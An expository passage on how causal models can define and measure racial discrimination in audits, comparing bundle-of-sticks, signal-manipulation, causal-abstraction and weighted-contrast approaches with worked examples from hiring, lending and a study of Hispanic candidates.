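Most replies to the social-construction objection address a technical version of it, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann published in 2020. A causal model must allow each variable to be changed separately, a requirement known as modularity. Mossé and colleagues explain the problem with an analogy to colour. Nobody can change an object from red to blue without also changing its shade, so a model cannot treat an object's colour as a cause of its shade. If a name like Jamal is part of what makes up race, as crimson is a way of being red, a model cannot contain both race and names as separate variables. Yet an analyst seems to need both to claim that changing the name reveals an effect of race.

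Sen and Wasow suggested in 2016 that researchers treat race as a "bundle of sticks", whose components include skin colour, name, dialect and neighbourhood. Nobody can change the whole bundle, but an experimenter can change one component and hold the others fixed. As Mossé and colleagues describe this account, racial discrimination occurs if any component of race causes worse treatment.

This gives an auditor a clear procedure, especially for a model with no race field, because she can change the ZIP code and observe the result. But if the bundle is large, the rule classes too much as discrimination. If the bundle includes education, an employer who prefers more educated applicants counts as discriminating by race, even when hiring surgeons. To avoid this, someone has to decide which components may legitimately affect which decisions, which is the moral judgement Kohler-Hausmann said nobody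 could avoid. She also worries that changing a component could change the bundle. If researchers flooded a city with résumés from applicants named Jamal, employers might come to see the name differently. Mossé and colleagues think this unlikely in a small experiment, though a change in public policy could have that effect.

In *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race*, Naftali Weinberger also doubts that any imaginable manipulation would change only a person's race. He proposes that audit studies manipulate signals of race. A name is an effect of race, not part of it, so changing the name on a résumé shows the employer what a change of race would have shown, at least through the name.

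Mossé and colleagues object that the proposal works only if everything an experimenter might change or hold fixed is a signal. If names, universities, incomes and social status are all mere signals, race itself can be little more than appearance and ancestry. Kohler-Hausmann rejects this thin view of race, so the proposal avoids her objection by assuming that its premise is false. Mossé and colleagues also doubt that a name sends an isolated signal, because it can change how an employer interprets the rest of a résumé. They argue that defining the treatment as perceived race raises a similar problem, because if race and education are entangled, perceptions of them will be too.

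The second complaint about signals matters to an auditor only if the auditor claims that the name changed the model's estimate of race and nothing else. If a language model rates a degree from the same university differently under the names Greg and Jamal, that difference is part of the name's effect, and comparing the two versions captures it.

### Race as a higher-level variable

Mossé and colleagues propose placing race and its components in separate models, one more abstract than the other. They introduce the idea with a bird trained to peck at anything red. In a detailed model, crimson and scarlet objects make the bird peck, while cyan and turquoise ones do not. In a simpler model, red objects make it peck and blue ones do not. An alignment maps each value in the detailed model to a value in the simpler one, so that crimson and scarlet both become red.

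Almost any mapping counts as an alignment, so they add a condition called causal consistency. Given a change in the detailed model, such as repainting a crimson ball cyan, one can work out its effect on pecking and translate the result into the simpler model, or translate the change first (red to blue) and work out its effect there. The alignment is consistent if both routes always give the same answer. If the bird pecked at crimson but ignored scarlet, the alignment would fail, because "red" would have no single effect.

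In the case of race, the detailed model contains a person's ancestry, appearance, name, schooling and social position, and an alignment maps combinations of these to racial categories. Nobody can change race without changing some of its components, but this is no longer a problem, because modularity has to hold only within each model. Mossé and colleagues then describe what the résumé experiment assumes. Many different people could have a given résumé. Let Race₁ be the most common race among those who could have the first résumé, and Race₂ the most common among those who could have the second. The experiment measures an effect of race if

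P(callback | do(Race₁)) − P(callback | do(Race₂)) = P(callback | do(Résumé₁)) − P(callback | do(Résumé₂))

where "do" marks an intervention. The right-hand side is what the experimenter measures, and consistency is what justifies the equals sign.

Exact consistency is too much to expect. Changing an applicant's name from "Greg" to "Jamal" and changing their university from "Harvard" to "Howard" both change their most likely race, but the two changes may affect callbacks differently. Mossé and colleagues therefore accept approximate consistency, which requires the separate effects to be close to their average in almost every case. Suppose changing the name lowers the callback rate by 3 percentage points and changing the university lowers it by 4. The average, 3.5 points, would then be a reasonable summary of the effect of race. If the effects were 0 and 7 points, the average would still be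 3.5 but would not be close to either effect.

They regard consistency as largely an empirical question, and for language models some of the evidence is unfavourable. Tonneau and colleagues found that different signals of race often produce gaps in opposite directions in the same model. In those cases, no single number could describe the effect of race, but an auditor can still report the effect of each signal.

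Even a consistent alignment is not enough, because the people compared must also be relevant to a claim of discrimination. Few real people may match the résumé with Jamal's name on it, and those few may be unlike most people called Jamal. Mossé and colleagues do not think this always matters. An auditor may believe that Black students from mostly white schools deserve the same opportunities as their white classmates, however few of them there are. But finding no gap between those groups does not rule out discrimination. To rule it out, the auditor would have to check every relevant comparison, including one between students from the schools that Black and white students typically attend.

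The US Supreme Court's 2020 ruling in *Bostock v. Clayton County*, on the firing of a gay man, shows how a finding of discrimination can depend on the comparison chosen. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would not have fired, and found sex discrimination. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. Both sides changed his sex, but the majority held fixed the sex of the people he was attracted to, while the dissenters held fixed his attraction to his own sex.

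Some critics say that discrimination claims do not describe causes. When parents forbid a girl called Oona to watch *Game of Thrones* "because she is a child", the explanation seems to lie in the norms surrounding childhood and not in her age. Mossé and colleagues reply that this sentence can answer either of two causal questions. The first is whether her parents would let her watch if she were an adult, with an adult's social position. The second is whether they would let her watch if society had different norms for children. In the case of race, an audit addresses the first kind of question. It does not measure how employers would behave if society attached different meanings to being Black.

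Their framework shows that race can be a cause even if it consists partly of social facts. It does not supply the alignment, which they say is partly a moral choice, so an auditor who uses the framework still has to decide what belongs to race and which people to compare.

### All else equal, within race, and in between

Leavitt offers a more direct way to use that decision in a calculation. He observes that Sen and Wasow and their critics both assume an effect of race must hold everything else equal. Sen and Wasow study one component of race at a time, while the critics conclude that race as a whole has no such effect. Leavitt rejects the assumption. In his view, descent (actual or presumed) determines who counts as Black or white, so a white arrestee in Brownsville may be unexpected but is still white. A researcher can therefore pair either race with any set of covariates, including different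 covariates for each race.

His opening example is a hiring experiment in France. The researchers compared an apparently Muslim applicant with an apparently Christian one, both of Senegalese origin, and found that employers were less likely to respond positively to the Muslim applicant. Holding origin fixed isolated the effect of religion, but it also left out the people at the centre of the French debate, Muslims of North African origin and Christians of European origin.

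Let v be the covariates in a file. Let ȳ(b, v) be the average response that the decision-makers in a study would give to a file with those covariates marked Black, and ȳ(w, v) the average if it is marked white. Leavitt's all-else-equal effect is

all-else-equal contrast = Σᵥ ρ(v) [ȳ(b, v) − ȳ(w, v)]

where ρ(v) is the weight on each covariate profile, which is the same for both races. At the other extreme, each race has its own weights, q_b and q_w, which describe how common each profile is within that race:

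within-race contrast = Σᵥ q_b(v) ȳ(b, v) − Σᵥ q_w(v) ȳ(w, v)

Between these lie mixed contrasts. The researcher splits the covariates into some that she holds fixed, s, and others that she lets vary with race, r. The fixed ones get common weights, and the free ones get race-specific weights among files with the same s:

mixed contrast = Σₛ ρ(s) [Σᵣ q_b(r | s) ȳ(b, s, r) − Σᵣ q_w(r | s) ȳ(w, s, r)]

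In the first table's bank example, when only scores differed between races, the all-else-equal contrast is zero. The within-race contrast weights the approval rates for high and low scores by how common those scores are within each race, so it is (0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 30) − (0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 30) = −15 points. When treatment differed and scores did not, both contrasts are −15 points.

For a single fixed classifier, the within-race contrast is the raw gap, provided the weights come from the applicants themselves. Leavitt correctly calls it causal because it compares how the same decision-maker would respond to different files, but the effect it measures is that of changing the whole file. The approval rate falls by 15 points when the model is given files typical of Black applicants instead of files typical of white applicants, and the race entry may contribute nothing to that drop.

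Mixed contrasts, which hold some covariates fixed and let others vary with race, are often closer to what people argue about. In a study of police force, a researcher might hold fixed whether a civilian openly carried a weapon, since that can justify force, but let dress and neighbourhood vary, since they cannot. Health researchers have long used such contrasts. The US Institute of Medicine defined a racial disparity as a difference in care that is not due to factors such as patients' needs or preferences. Researchers who follow this definition hold health fixed and let income and education vary with race.

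Another example is the bank that favoured its own account holders and so refused Black applicants more often. Suppose its approval rates, and the share of each race with an account, are the same at every credit score. The gap is then zero if both the score and the account are held fixed, but −16 points if only the score is. An auditor who thinks having an account is no reason to approve a loan will want the second figure.

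### What randomisation does and does not decide

Researchers often defend the all-else-equal design as necessary for sound inference. Leavitt argues that this defence confuses two properties of an experiment. An assignment is unit-blind if every decision-maker has the same chance of receiving each kind of file. It is profile-blind if a file is equally likely to be marked Black whatever its covariates.

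Suppose an experiment sends prosecutors files from rich and poor neighbourhoods. It marks 75% of the files from poor neighbourhoods Black and 25% of those from rich ones, so the assignment is not profile-blind. But if each of the four kinds of file is as likely to go to one prosecutor as to another, the prosecutors who receive one kind differ from the others only by chance. The average response to each kind is then an unbiased estimate of how all the prosecutors would respond to it. The researcher can combine the four averages using the same neighbourhood weights for both races or different ones, and either result is an unbiased estimate of the contrast those weights define.

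If the assignment is not unit-blind, the averages can mix the effect of the file with differences between prosecutors. This happens when prosecutors in heavily policed areas receive more files marked Black and also charge more people of every race. Leavitt would use the word "confounding" only for this problem. He would not apply it to an association between race and neighbourhood in the files, because the researcher can choose whether to keep that association.

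Leavitt proves that a unit-blind assignment is enough to estimate any contrast in the family, as long as every kind of file with a positive weight has some chance of appearing. Profile-blindness matters only if the researcher takes the weights from the design, and it then produces the all-else-equal contrast. Many researchers take the weights from the design without comment. In a review that Leavitt cites, in 88% of articles on experiments with randomly varied profiles, every value of a trait had the same chance of appearing, and fewer than 4% of articles included a theoretical reason in the main text for the probabilities used.

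This answers part of the social-construction objection. Randomisation can produce a sound estimate of an effect in which neighbourhood and schooling vary with race, but it cannot determine whether the effect should be defined that way. Leavitt agrees with Hu and Kohler-Hausmann that this choice is substantive and often moral. He disagrees that moral judgement must also enter the statistical inference.

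### The candidate who speaks Spanish

Leavitt shows how much the choice can matter by reanalysing an experiment by Zárate and colleagues (2024) on whether Hispanic voters prefer Hispanic candidates. Hispanic adults in the United States each read about a state representative called either Josh Martin, described as white, or Josué Martínez, described as Latino. They then heard a campaign speech that was either entirely in English or included two sentences in Spanish, spoken with an American or a native accent. The same actor recorded all the speeches. The outcome was an index from 0 to 1 that combined participants' trust in the candidate, liking for him, willingness to vote for him and sense of being represented.

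Leavitt based the weights on the accents of real candidates for the US House of Representatives who aired advertisements in Spanish between 2010 and 2018. Of these candidates, 49 were Anglo (white and non-Hispanic) and 77 were Hispanic. The common weights are the average of the two groups' accent distributions, weighted by the number of candidates in each group.

| | American accent | Native accent |
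|---|---|---|
| Average rating, Anglo candidate | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Average rating, Hispanic candidate | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Share of real Anglo candidates | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Share of real Hispanic candidates | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Common weight | 0.48 | 0.52 |

With the accent held fixed, the effect of being Hispanic is

0.48 × (0.49 − 0.49) + 0.52 × (0.62 − 0.63) ≈ −0.01

With the accent free to vary with ethnicity, it is

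(0.17 × 0.49 + 0.83 × 0.62) − (0.96 × 0.49 + 0.04 × 0.63) ≈ 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10

The 95% confidence interval is −0.05 to 0.03 for the first figure and 0.04 to 0.15 for the second, so the same participants show no preference for Hispanic candidates under one definition and a clear preference under the other.

The ratings in the table hardly depend on the candidate's ethnicity. If participants had ignored it and given every American accent 0.49 and every native accent 0.625, the second figure would still have been 0.11. Leavitt concludes that Hispanic voters reward Hispanic candidates, or at least those who speak as Hispanic candidates usually do, but the result could equally be described as a preference for fluent Spanish, which Hispanic candidates are more likely to speak. The two descriptions differ only for someone who regards the language as a separate skill rather than as part of being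 Hispanic.

The first figure also covers only the speeches with some Spanish. When the speech was entirely in English, participants rated the Hispanic candidate higher, so holding language fixed does not always make the preference disappear.

Participants' perceptions support Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's claim that people interpret race and other features in light of each other. When the Anglo candidate spoke only English, 8% of participants took him to be Hispanic. When he spoke Spanish with a native accent, 35% did, although they had read that he was white. Similarly, 6% took the Hispanic candidate to be white when he spoke English, and 35% did when he spoke Spanish with an American accent. Giving both candidates the same accent therefore narrowed the difference in their perceived ethnicity. Rose (2022) argues that researchers should measure this difference in perceived identity instead of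 relying on recorded race.

To estimate the effect of perceived ethnicity, Leavitt divides the effect of the name and label on ratings by their effect on the share of participants who perceived the candidate as Hispanic, which gives 0.14 for the English speech. This method assumes that the Hispanic name and label made nobody less likely to perceive the candidate as Hispanic, and that participants whose perception of ethnicity did not change drew no other conclusions from the name. Participants whose perception did change may also have changed their other impressions of the candidate. In a separate survey, people rated the name Josué as much more foreign than typical white names and somewhat more working-class. The 0.14 may therefore include the effects of those impressions, and Leavitt sees no need to remove them if they are part of what it means to be perceived as Hispanic.

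### Matched groups of atypical people

All of these results assume that researchers assign files to decision-makers at random. Researchers who use records of real applicants don't have this random assignment, and Leavitt leaves observational studies to future work. A fixed classifier removes one problem, because it judges every file and so no file can go to a harsher decision-maker. The auditor still needs a record of every input she claims to hold fixed.

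When an auditor cannot see one of a model's inputs, whether her estimate is right depends on which contrast she means to estimate. In an earlier example, an auditor matched applicants on credit score without seeing their debts and found a 20-point gap, although the model ignored race. Her figure exactly equals the mixed contrast, which holds credit score fixed and lets debt vary with race, but the all-else-equal contrast is zero. She did not choose to estimate the mixed contrast, however, and a lender would reply that debt is a good reason to refuse a loan.

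When racial groups overlap little on a covariate, matching produces a sample that represents neither group well. Suppose a bank has 1,000 Black applicants, of whom 950 live in the east district and 50 in the west, and 1,000 white applicants, of whom 50 live in the east and 950 in the west. The bank's model ignores race and approves 50% of applicants from the east and 80% of those from the west. An auditor who pairs Black and white applicants from the same district can form only 50 pairs in each. Half of the Black applicants in her pairs live in the west, compared with 5% of all the bank's Black applicants, and half of the white applicants in her pairs live in the east, compared with 5% of all its white applicants. She finds no gap in approval rates, although the bank approves 51.5% of all its Black applicants and 78.5% of all its white applicants.

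She could instead include everyone by comparing approval rates within each district and weighting the districts equally. The gap would still be zero, but the 50 white applicants in the east, out of 1,000 white applicants overall, would get half the weight in the white average. Leavitt proves more generally that when two groups' covariates barely overlap, a common set of weights must either cover only a small part of each group or put weight on profiles that are rare in one of them.

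How much this matters depends on whether a classifier or a person makes the decisions. If the auditor has every input to a fixed classifier, the decisions on the 50 white applicants in the east show exactly how it treats such files, however unusual those applicants are. A human loan officer might find a white applicant from the east unusual and treat her differently from other white applicants. Her case would then reveal little about how the officer treats white people in general.

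In either case, the gap of zero measures only whether race matters among people from the same district. Leavitt suggests that researchers either report several contrasts, so that readers can see how the finding depends on the choice, or commit to one and defend it. For this bank, the auditor would report a gap of zero with the district held fixed and 27 points with it free to vary. If she reports only the zero as proof that the bank treats Black applicants fairly, she assumes that living in the east is a good reason to refuse someone a loan. She could check that assumption by finding out whether borrowers from the east repay less often.
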